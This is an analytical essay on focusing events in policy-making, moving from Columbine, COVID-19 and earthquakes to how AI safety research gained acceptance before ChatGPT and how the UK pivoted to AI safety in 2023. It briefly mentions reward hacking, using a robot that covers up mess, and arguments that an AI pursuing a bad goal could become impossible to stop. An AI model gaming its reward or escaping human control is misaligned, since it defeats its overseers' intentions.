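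Congress responded to Columbine mainly with harsher penalties and money for school security. Birkland attributes this partly to Congress's limited powers, since it can't easily restrict entertainment and doesn't run schools. Congress could change gun laws, but the National Rifle Association had great influence in that area. Opponents of new gun laws also had the easier task, since they only needed to delay until attention faded. They argued that acting quickly would be rash and that it was wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain.

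### What COVID-19 did to the agenda

COVID-19 shows how far attention can rise without producing preventive reform. DeLeo and his co-authors compared disease cases with mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They covered six sets of outbreaks and used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely.

The model measures each disease's quarterly case numbers in standard deviations, which describe how much those numbers typically varied. For COVID-19, one standard deviation was about 1.73 million cases, and the paper associates an increase of that size with almost 70% more congressional entries and over 300% more newspaper stories. For SARS, one standard deviation was 685 cases, and the paper associates that increase with 16% more entries and 32% more stories.

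The paper takes these percentages directly from its coefficients for COVID-19, which were 0.706 for Congress and 3.394 for the *Times*. Models of this type normally use a logarithmic scale. If this one did, the coefficients imply that congressional entries roughly doubled and *Times* stories increased about thirtyfold. COVID-19 is far ahead of the other outbreaks in the *Times* on either reading. However, the figures don't measure attention per case. An increase of one standard deviation in avian influenza was only about eight cases, and it was associated with a 32% rise in congressional entries.

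Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. They funded testing, treatment and economic support, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. None tried to prevent another pandemic. The study covers only the first nine months of COVID-19, when Congress was still dealing with the emergency and working partly from home, so it doesn't show whether preventive laws came later. But it does show that an event can dominate the agenda, and even produce a great deal of legislation, before anyone has reconsidered the policies that failed.

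### Whether repeated events matter more

Several events may persuade people that something is wrong when one could look like a fluke. O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, tested this idea on American states' decisions to buy out land that often floods. O'Donovan argued that accumulated events should matter more than the rarity of any one of them. The results were more modest. Single events could still trigger change, and exploratory results suggested that events accumulated over the preceding three years also mattered. DeLeo and colleagues later cited the study for the stronger claim that one-off events tend not to open policy windows.

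Other evidence on whether repeated disasters lead to change is mixed. Nohrstedt's team found no link between the frequency of disasters and better policy. Three huge oil spills between 1976 and 1979 produced no comprehensive law, but the smaller spills that followed the *Exxon Valdez* probably helped a bill already advancing. Birkland suspects that events can become so frequent that they stop attracting attention.

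Repeated disasters seem more likely to change policy when specialists keep track of the lessons. In the lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) listed six American earthquakes that had triggered policy change but found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy. Earthquakes had struck repeatedly in California, where a large community of seismologists and engineers could respond to each one with proposals. Hurricanes were more scattered, fewer specialists pressed for action, and the main remedy, restricting where people could build, was unpopular. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but waited until 2004 to create one for windstorms, modelled on the earthquake programme.

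That specialist community was partly a product of earthquakes. California's business promoters largely denied the danger after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America that year. The Alaska earthquake of 1964 led first to a huge scientific study. Birkland notes in *Lessons of Disaster* that the 1977 law, passed thirteen years later, addressed concerns the Alaska earthquake had helped to raise. Anyone looking only for effects within two years would have concluded that the earthquake had failed to change policy. An event that changes no laws may still prompt research that helps a later event change them.

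### Five conditions and the three main cases

These comparisons suggest that an event is more likely to bring change when there is prior research, a ready remedy, an actor able to adopt it, weak or divided opposition, and repetition. The three main cases met these conditions to different degrees.

| | Morris worm | Ozone hole | COMPAS investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior research | Strong on military secrecy, thin on ordinary networks | Strong | Young but growing |
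| Ready remedy | Informal teamwork that CERT could formalise | Limits on CFCs | None that courts agreed on |
| Actor able to adopt it | DARPA, for CERT | Governments already in talks | Researchers, for new work; courts and counties, for reform |
| Opposition | Little to CERT | Strong, then weakening | The vendor, and disagreement over what is fair |
| Repetition | Smaller break-ins | Every spring | Daily use of scores, but no second event as prominent |
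| Main change | CERT within weeks; little in research for a decade | New research, then a stricter treaty | New research; little in courts |

The most informative comparisons are between different effects of the same event. The worm led to an emergency team but not to a well-funded research field, and the COMPAS story redirected researchers but hardly affected courts. How dramatic each event was can't explain why its effects differed. The areas differed in whether somebody had both a usable response and the power to adopt it.

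Repetition has the weakest support of the five. CERT did not need a second worm, and school shootings have recurred for decades.

### The problem of hindsight

A sceptic can reply that these conditions are easy to find once the outcome is known. Birkland calls his own theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains events only after their effects have appeared. The term "ready remedy" is so loose that if DARPA had done nothing in 1988, historians could have explained this by saying, correctly, that nobody had a plan. The strength of opposition is just as hard to pin down. The unanimous votes of 1990 make resistance to the oil bill look weak, but it had been strong enough to block the bill for fourteen years. The spill may have weakened it, in which case weak opposition was a result of the event rather than a condition for its success.

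There are also too few cases. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so three cases, or even ten, can't show which conditions matter. A defender could explain away almost any failure by pointing to whichever condition was missing.

Evidence against the conditions would include a set of events that met all five but brought change no more often than other events did, or frequent change where most of the conditions were absent. California offers a partial example of the second. It passed a law on safer school buildings in 1933, the year of the Long Beach earthquake, when structural engineering was only beginning to become an established discipline. Prior research may therefore help without being necessary.

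A fair test would select events that meet Birkland's definition, regardless of what followed, and have people who don't know the outcomes rate the conditions. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest comparing countries that had similar disasters but different results, such as Chile and Japan. If raters could not predict from the earlier situation which country would report more reform, the list would have little value. Researchers could also rate events whose consequences are still unknown, including recent AI incidents, as long as they publish the ratings before governments respond.

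## How accepted AI safety was before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a survey that had closed almost four months earlier, most machine-learning researchers already wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and that share barely changed over the following year. This is the best evidence that ChatGPT did not make the field respectable among researchers. But respondents could support more research without committing to anything, and most of them also thought that people's concerns about AI came largely from misunderstanding it.

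### From superintelligence to cleaning robots

Ten years before ChatGPT, the worry was mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Müller and Bostrom (2016) write in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people expected such machines within a few decades and saw serious risks, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. They surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and told them in the invitation that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

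Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued that a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal could become too powerful for anyone to stop. Oxford University Press published the book, which gave the argument some academic standing. But Bostrom is a philosopher, and the book offered machine-learning researchers who accepted its argument little guidance on what experiments to run.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers together with people worried about superintelligence at a meeting in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed an accompanying open letter that called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Signing the letter committed people to very little, since hardly anyone opposes that goal, and this probably helped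 attract mainstream signers.

The research agenda came in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They set out five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
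- **Reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for seeing no mess covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't check every decision about what is rubbish, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

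*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately focused on problems that researchers could study with the systems they had. None of the five requires a superintelligent machine. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems "very practical" and noted that some were already in OpenAI Gym, its toolkit for testing learning programs. Two years later, Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, still ranked the paper among the most important on the subject.

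"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so the concern now had supporters inside the institutions that built AI. By 2017 OpenAI and Google's DeepMind both had safety teams, and that year the teams jointly published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, so the supposed focusing event was partly a product of safety research. In 2021 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, a company whose stated purpose was safety.

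Governments were more reserved. In an October 2016 report on AI, the White House accepted that it was prudent to give some attention to harmful superintelligence but concluded that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI" (quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, 2016).

### What researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". It defines this as AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its four examples are making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formally verifying AI systems, and researching policies for spreading AI's benefits.

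*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016 and was sent to 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of two leading conferences, now called NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the survey among about 4,271 authors from the same conferences in 2021. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers a third round, which used more than 18,000 working email addresses for authors from six leading venues. Respondents saw only some of the questions, so the number who answered this one is much smaller than the number who took part.

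| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June | June–August | October |
| Responses (rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answers to the safety question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| **More or much more** | **49%** | **69%** | **70%** |

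Sources differ slightly on the 2016 baseline. The text of the original paper gives 48%, but the figures in its table add up to 47%. AI Impacts used 49% in its 2022 comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the full paper on the two later surveys, also uses 49%, and it puts the 2022 figure at 68%, not 69%. With 167 answers in 2016, two percentage points is about three people, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect the conclusion.

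Sampling error matters more. With samples of this size, the true rise between 2016 and 2022 could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 points around the measured 20, but it was not due to chance alone. Nearly all of the increase was in the strongest answer, "much more", which went from 14% to 33%.

The 2022 result also predates ChatGPT. Grace (2022) published the 69% and 49% figures in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* on 4 August 2022, so nobody could have adjusted them with ChatGPT in mind.

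Support gained one or two points by October 2023, compared with the roughly four it would have gained at its average rate between 2016 and 2022. Because the 2022 sample was small, the surveys could have missed a true rise of seven or eight points, but not a surge as large as the earlier one. By the first two tests, timing and growth beyond the earlier trend, ChatGPT did not cause the change in researchers' answers.

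### A fourth survey and a missing fifth

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2016 survey, reports a survey of researchers from September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) responded, and 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority. If that figure is comparable with the others, the whole rise happened by autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

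The 2019 result may not be comparable with the 2016 one, because Zhang and colleagues had rewritten the definition of AI safety. They described it as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". A researcher could want all of that without holding any view on long-term risk, and the examples in the survey may also have affected the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may account for some of the difference from 2016. The 2019 result is good evidence that researchers broadly supported work on reliability, but weaker evidence of when support on the original question rose.

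AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon", so the latest published results are from October 2023. That survey took place eleven months after ChatGPT's release, too early to show any slower effect through new students, grants and jobs.

### Who answered

A response rate of 15 to 21% allows considerable bias, since people who care about AI risk may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to limit this by keeping its invitations vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", and participants received $50. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few people left when they reached the questions about risk.

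AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part in its surveys, but there are not many of them. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, excluding them would lower the share of respondents who wanted it only from 70% to about 67%. A steady bias would also affect the level of support more than the trend.

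The low response rate among senior researchers is a bigger worry. People with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and in 2016 nonrespondents had more citations and longer careers than respondents. Senior people review papers, hire staff and award grants, so their opinions have more influence on whether a field is considered legitimate. AI Impacts did find that seniority made little difference to one related answer: 56% of respondents with over 10,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, compared with 58% of all respondents.

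### What did change after the release

The surveys could detect a rapid change of opinion, because they detected one about when advanced AI will arrive. AI Impacts also asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

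Related forecasts also show that researchers came to expect faster AI progress between the two surveys. The date for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116, and researchers expected 21 of 32 specific tasks sooner than they had a year earlier. ChatGPT was only one of several striking advances in that period, so it can't account for the whole shift.

Grace and colleagues found that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. The median estimate of that chance stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. Many researchers evidently changed their views on how soon advanced AI would come, but not on how dangerous it would be or how much safety work it called for.

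However, respondents to the safety question judged priority relative to the current level, which was rising. Governments and companies paid far more attention to AI risk in October 2023 than in summer 2022, so someone who answered "more" both times may have wanted a good deal more in absolute terms the second time. The steady 70% therefore can't prove that ChatGPT left researchers' ambitions for the field unchanged. Safety research was also growing before 2022, so the earlier rise of 20 points probably understates the change as well.

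### Whether approval meant much

A researcher can agree that somebody should do more safety research and still think poorly of the people who do it. Answering "more" in AI Impacts' survey takes nothing away from the respondent's own field, and only one of the survey's four examples of safety research concerns existential risk.

Another set of questions in the same surveys summarises an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a highly capable system will pursue the objective it was given even where this conflicts with human values, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents say whether the problem is important, and then how valuable it is to work on it today compared with other problems in AI. The second question is harder to answer out of politeness, because respondents have to compare the problem with their own work.

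In 2016, 70% of respondents thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, but only about 8% thought it was more valuable to work on than other problems, and 63% thought it was less valuable. The objection was therefore largely right about 2016, when researchers accepted the concern in principle but did not consider working on it a good use of their time.

By summer 2022 the share who considered the problem more valuable than others had risen to 27%, and in 2023 it was 31%. On this stricter measure, too, most of the change came before ChatGPT. The release may have affected the other answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who thought the problem less valuable than others fell from 40% to 30%, but the share who ranked it among the most important problems in the field also fell, from 21% to 13%, so opinion seems to have moved towards the middle.

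Other answers show that acceptance was limited in 2022. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 59% of respondents said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The figure was still 55% in 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a separate 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a large minority for such a strong claim, though only about 5% of the target group took part.

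Testimony from the time suggests less acceptance than the survey results do. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), a blog post, quotes a press report in which Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, went on stage to rebut the writer Sam Harris. Etzioni said that the people worrying about superintelligence were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists it was "very much a fringe argument". But he opposed the idea and had reason to play down its support, and in the AI Impacts survey two years earlier, the median researcher had given a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

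*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) restated the safety agenda for mainstream researchers five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", meaning hazards in how people deploy AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who wanted the field to grow, explained in a later post with a co-author that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Even in 2021, people who believed in that risk thought it wise to keep most of the discussion out of a technical paper.

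Zhang's team asked researchers to rate 13 challenges in governing AI. Researchers gave high ratings to preventing bias in criminal justice and preventing failures of critical AI systems, but they rated value alignment, which includes keeping AI in line with human values, significantly lower than the American public did. They seem to have accepted safety as making systems dependable well before they accepted it as protection against losing control of AI. "Concrete Problems" had made it possible to support work on dependability without committing to the concern about control.

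How accepted AI safety was just before ChatGPT depends on the measure. Over two thirds of the field wanted more safety research, and about a quarter thought its central problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, but a paper that openly discussed extinction could still lose readers. Few researchers worked on safety full-time, although in 2019, 15% of Zhang's respondents said they were "very familiar" with it, a label explained in the questionnaire as having worked on the topic.

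### What caused the earlier rise

Advocacy had its most visible successes too early to explain the rise by itself. Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter all came before the survey of May and June 2016, so the 49% already included their immediate effects. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) mentions a perception at the time that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among researchers. The group could not tell from public statements whether only a vocal minority was concerned or the concern was more widespread, which was one reason the survey was useful. Advocacy may well have continued to have a gradual effect after 2016, but that doesn't obviously explain an acceleration.

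The technical papers fit the timing of the rise better. "Concrete Problems" came out a week before the first survey closed, when most respondents had probably already answered. That survey therefore measured opinion just before the field had a widely read agenda, and the next comparable survey measured it six years later. If the 2019 result is roughly right, most of the rise came in the first three of those years, when safety teams were forming at the laboratories and before the largest language models appeared.

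Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors had aimed their 2021 paper at machine-learning researchers, and that the field should suggest problems that could build a community and gradually win support for safety. He wanted more than a third of the research community to work on such problems. None of the surveys asked people whether a paper had changed their minds, so they don't show whether this strategy worked.

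Progress in AI is the main rival explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, AI systems went from laboratory demonstrations to products that people used every day, and language models became fluent enough to be misused. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, saying it was concerned about malicious uses. Hendrycks and colleagues cited recent large-scale models as a reason for revising the agenda. Researchers who had watched their own systems fail in unexpected ways would have known that reliability mattered without hearing it from philosophers.

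Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research rose by 20 points, while the forecast date for human-level AI moved by only one year. Over the next year the date moved by thirteen years and support hardly changed. These figures don't fit the explanation that progress raised support by making human-level AI seem close. A more plausible explanation is that deployment made present-day failures familiar. Researchers also became less hopeful between 2016 and 2022. The median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome from advanced AI fell from 20% to 10%, while the chance of an extremely bad one did not change.

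The respondents had also changed. The pool of authors at the two conferences more than doubled between the first two surveys, so many respondents in 2022 had entered the field after "Concrete Problems" appeared. They may have learned about safety as students, as one topic among many, while their older colleagues may never have changed their minds. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted the people who had completed the 2016 survey, to compare the same researchers over time. Their answers would be the best available evidence on whether individuals changed their minds or newcomers brought different views.

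## What ChatGPT's release changed in the press and in government

The number of news articles about AI rose more than sixfold in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Machine-learning researchers hardly changed their answers about safety research over the same period, so the release seems to have mattered more to journalists and politicians than to the field. But heads of government began to speak of AI as a possible threat to humanity only in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI had released a stronger model and prominent scientists had issued public warnings, so it is hard to say whether ChatGPT, the stronger model or the warnings prompted them to do so.

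### A successful product as a focusing event

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) calls ChatGPT's launch a focusing event and cites Birkland, but the launch meets only part of his definition. It was sudden, as OpenAI put a free chatbot on the web and millions of people tried it within days. Product launches are common, but few reach so many people so quickly. Most officials learned of ChatGPT when everyone else did, though specialists had a head start because developers had been able to use OpenAI's earlier language models since 2020.

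The definition also requires harm, or a sign that greater harm is possible, and ChatGPT's release fits this requirement poorly. ChatGPT worked, and people liked it. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, lists some of what later went wrong with chatbots and similar tools: students cheated on assignments, a lawyer filed a brief that cited invented cases, and a Microsoft travel article named a food bank as a top tourist attraction. None of these incidents was a disaster, and they came to light gradually. The harm also didn't fall on one definable community, although writers had an obvious grievance, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI in scripts.

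Neither the ozone hole nor ChatGPT's release hurt anyone directly, but scientists already knew that losing ozone would cause more skin cancer. There was no such established link between a fluent chatbot and humans losing control of AI. To take that risk seriously, a politician had to accept that AI systems would keep improving and that their makers might be unable to control them. ChatGPT was at most evidence that the systems would keep improving.

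Rauchfleisch and his co-authors avoid the difficulty by widening the idea of a focusing event to include impressive feats, which draw attention to a technology's potential, as well as accidents, which draw attention to its risks. This is closer to Kingdon's broader usage, which covers symbols and policymakers' personal experience. ChatGPT was a symbol of AI in general, and any minister could try it at home.

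### What happened to news coverage

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, of which eight were American, five British and five Indian. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it, a little over six times as many, although the paper's abstract calls the increase tenfold.

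That jump was too large to be the continuation of an existing trend. Coverage of AI had grown strongly since about 2014, but one earlier study of respected English-language outlets found that it had declined after 2018. At most of the 18 sites, between half and three quarters of the articles published after the release mentioned ChatGPT.

The exact size of the increase is less certain. The researchers found their articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages and miss some earlier ones. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months. The sample also leaves out paywalled newspapers, such as the *New York Times*, which many officials read. The second period runs to the end of May 2023, so it includes the stronger model and most of the scientists' warnings, and a six-month average can't separate their effect from ChatGPT's.

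The articles became more numerous, and the share containing language about danger, such as risks, weapons or warnings, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two of the researchers read 400 sentences that contained such language. Each judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two thirds of those from after it.

Even so, most of the increase in articles using danger language came from the growth in AI coverage rather than the change in tone. The percentages imply about 300 such articles in the first six months and about 2,260 in the second. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 1,900 in the second six months.

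Few of these articles were about superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, appeared in about 1.9% of articles in both periods (15 articles before the release and 100 after). The growth in talk of danger was mainly about particular uses of AI, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and threats the articles left vague.

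Swedish opinion pages followed a similar pattern. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) classified 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, using a search that covered 2000 to October 2023. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, especially those about short-term risks such as job losses and biased data. Only 11 of the 74 were mainly about long-term or existential risk. Academics wrote eight of these 11 and politicians wrote none. One mathematician was responsible for four.

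Tweets about ChatGPT became less favourable over the first two months, apparently without many users changing their minds. Rauchfleisch and his co-authors analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. People with programming and mathematics skills tended to join the discussion early and approve of the chatbot. People whose jobs centred on writing joined later and were more sceptical, and their arrival accounts for most of the shift. Twitter users are not typical of the public, but the result suggests that a change in average opinion may not mean that people were persuaded.

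### From the release to the Bletchley summit

The order of events matters here, because it rules out some explanations of what governments did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling for a pause in AI development |
| 29 March | Britain proposes to leave AI to its existing regulators |
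| 24 April | Britain announces a £100 million AI taskforce |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton explains why he has left Google |
| 24 May | The British prime minister meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 18 June | Britain gives its taskforce a leading role in safety research |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
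| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

The Future of Life Institute had also organised the 2015 open letter. Its new letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One signatory was Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

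The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, then published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

### How Britain changed course

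The British government shifted its emphasis from AI capability to safety within weeks. In March it planned to divide responsibility for AI among existing regulators, according to Rappler. In April the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described a new body responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in large AI models. In June the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the same body, with the same £100 million, as responsible for leading "vital AI safety research". Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay in April calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". By September the body he chaired was called the "Frontier AI Taskforce", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

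The emphasis therefore shifted between 24 April and 18 June, and probably by 24 May, when Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), is mostly positive about AI but lists existential threats among the risks discussed. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* notes that Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before. The pause letter and Hinton's departure could have caused this step, but the Center for AI Safety's statement couldn't have, because it came out six days later.

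The UK's National AI Strategy of September 2021, published fourteen months before ChatGPT's release, stated that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously, but no institution or budget came with that statement.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that the release of powerful models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread fear of an existential threat, and that the government changed its policy because it had come to see AI as a danger to humanity. Cheung concludes that the ability to define the problem for policymakers is becoming a form of power in its own right.

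The dates fit that explanation. It is harder to show that fear alone caused the change, because Britain also wanted a leading international role in AI, and a summit on a subject no other government had claimed was a good way to get one. The change was also easy to make, since the money had already been announced, the taskforce reported to ministers, and Parliament did not have to pass a law. DARPA had set up CERT quickly in 1988 for much the same reasons. Britain did not follow up with a law binding the companies that build the most powerful models.

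Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, also treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event and apply Kingdon's framework to it. They argue that the launch increased large technology companies' influence over policy. The meeting of 24 May fits this view, since Sunak's guests ran the companies that any new rules would apply to. Ryazanov and his co-authors likewise found that executives and political leaders featured more heavily in the news after the release.

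### The chatbot, the warnings or the whole year

ChatGPT's release largely explains the press coverage that followed, and it helps explain why governments took up generative AI at all. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* traces the first international initiatives on generative AI, namely the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the OECD and the British summit, to controversies that began with the launch. By contrast, *Looking through a policy window*, a review of 63 US federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, found little attention to focusing events that raised social or ethical concerns.

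But the release doesn't explain the months of delay, or why politicians talked about extinction when most of the coverage was about other things. Public worry was slow to rise too. In 2021, 37% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after the launch, and 52% by August 2023.

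The scientists' warnings fit this timing better, and they were explicitly about extinction, but similar warnings had failed before. The White House played down fears of superintelligence in 2016, a year after the Future of Life Institute's first open letter. That letter was milder than the 2023 letter, but the larger difference was that by 2023 readers had used a machine that could hold a conversation. The new models also partly prompted the warnings, since Hinton had changed his estimate because of what recent systems could do.

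Swedes had the same chatbot and read about the same letters as people in Britain, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the pause letter, is Swedish. Yet none of the 14 opinion pieces by politicians in Bruinsma's sample was mainly about long-term risk. Sweden leaves much of its AI regulation to the European Union, and newspaper articles are only one sign of what politicians care about. Still, the release and the warnings can't by themselves explain why Britain's government reacted so much more strongly than Sweden's.

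A third possibility is that concern built up over the year, with no single decisive event. The European University Institute's *Frontier AI power and the public interest* takes roughly this view, describing the summit and the Hiroshima process as responses to the rapid industrialisation of generative AI. Some AI governance researchers use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which a group is so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Such a moment could come from a book, a series of small failures or a steady run of impressive results, whereas a "warning shot" suggests one alarming incident that suddenly changes minds. The moment could also come at different times for politicians, company executives and the public.

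These terms suit 2023 well, but the year did not bring governments to such a moment by the concept's own definition. An extreme measure has to be very burdensome or far outside what people normally consider acceptable. A compulsory six-month pause would have qualified, but no government imposed one. The concept's main weakness is that nobody can observe that a measure was possible if no one adopts it, so a defender could still reply that a pause had become possible.

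The evidence suggests that ChatGPT and the scientists' warnings both contributed to the change. ChatGPT made AI a subject of wide public discussion, and the scientists persuaded some governments that the discussion should include the risk of human extinction. If ChatGPT had not been released, GPT-4 or a rival's chatbot would probably have attracted much of the same attention within a year. Governments would probably still have acted on generative AI without the warnings, but with a focus on fraud, jobs and copyright.

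### Why politicians took the warnings seriously

In 2018 Oren Etzioni dismissed fear of superintelligence as a fringe view among AI scientists. That became much harder to say after Hinton and Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The third winner, LeCun, continued to reject the idea. Hinton and Bengio's authority came from their work on neural networks, so their influence does not by itself show that published research on AI safety mattered.

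Earlier research did contribute, though, and some of the links are easy to trace. The pause letter supported its opening claim about profound risks with about a dozen citations, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper Dan Hendrycks co-wrote. Bruinsma and colleagues mention two *New York Times* pieces from March 2023, by the columnist Ezra Klein and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that reported how many AI experts feared an existential catastrophe. Both pieces relied on the AI Impacts survey from the summer before ChatGPT's release. Klein's column appeared on 12 March, before GPT-4 or the pause letter came out.

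Earlier work in the field had also put several of its researchers in positions where they could be heard. Hendrycks, who had played down existential risk in his 2021 paper, was running the Center for AI Safety when it published its statement. Dario Amodei, who was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was one of the three executives who met Sunak.

An event and a body of published research can therefore work together. The research had existed for years with little effect on governments, and ChatGPT's release alone did not show people what to fear or what to do about it. Once politicians wanted advice, they could find established researchers, a technical agenda and survey figures that predated the release. If the same chatbot had appeared in 2012, a warning about extinction would have relied on a few philosophers and some arguments about machines that did not exist.

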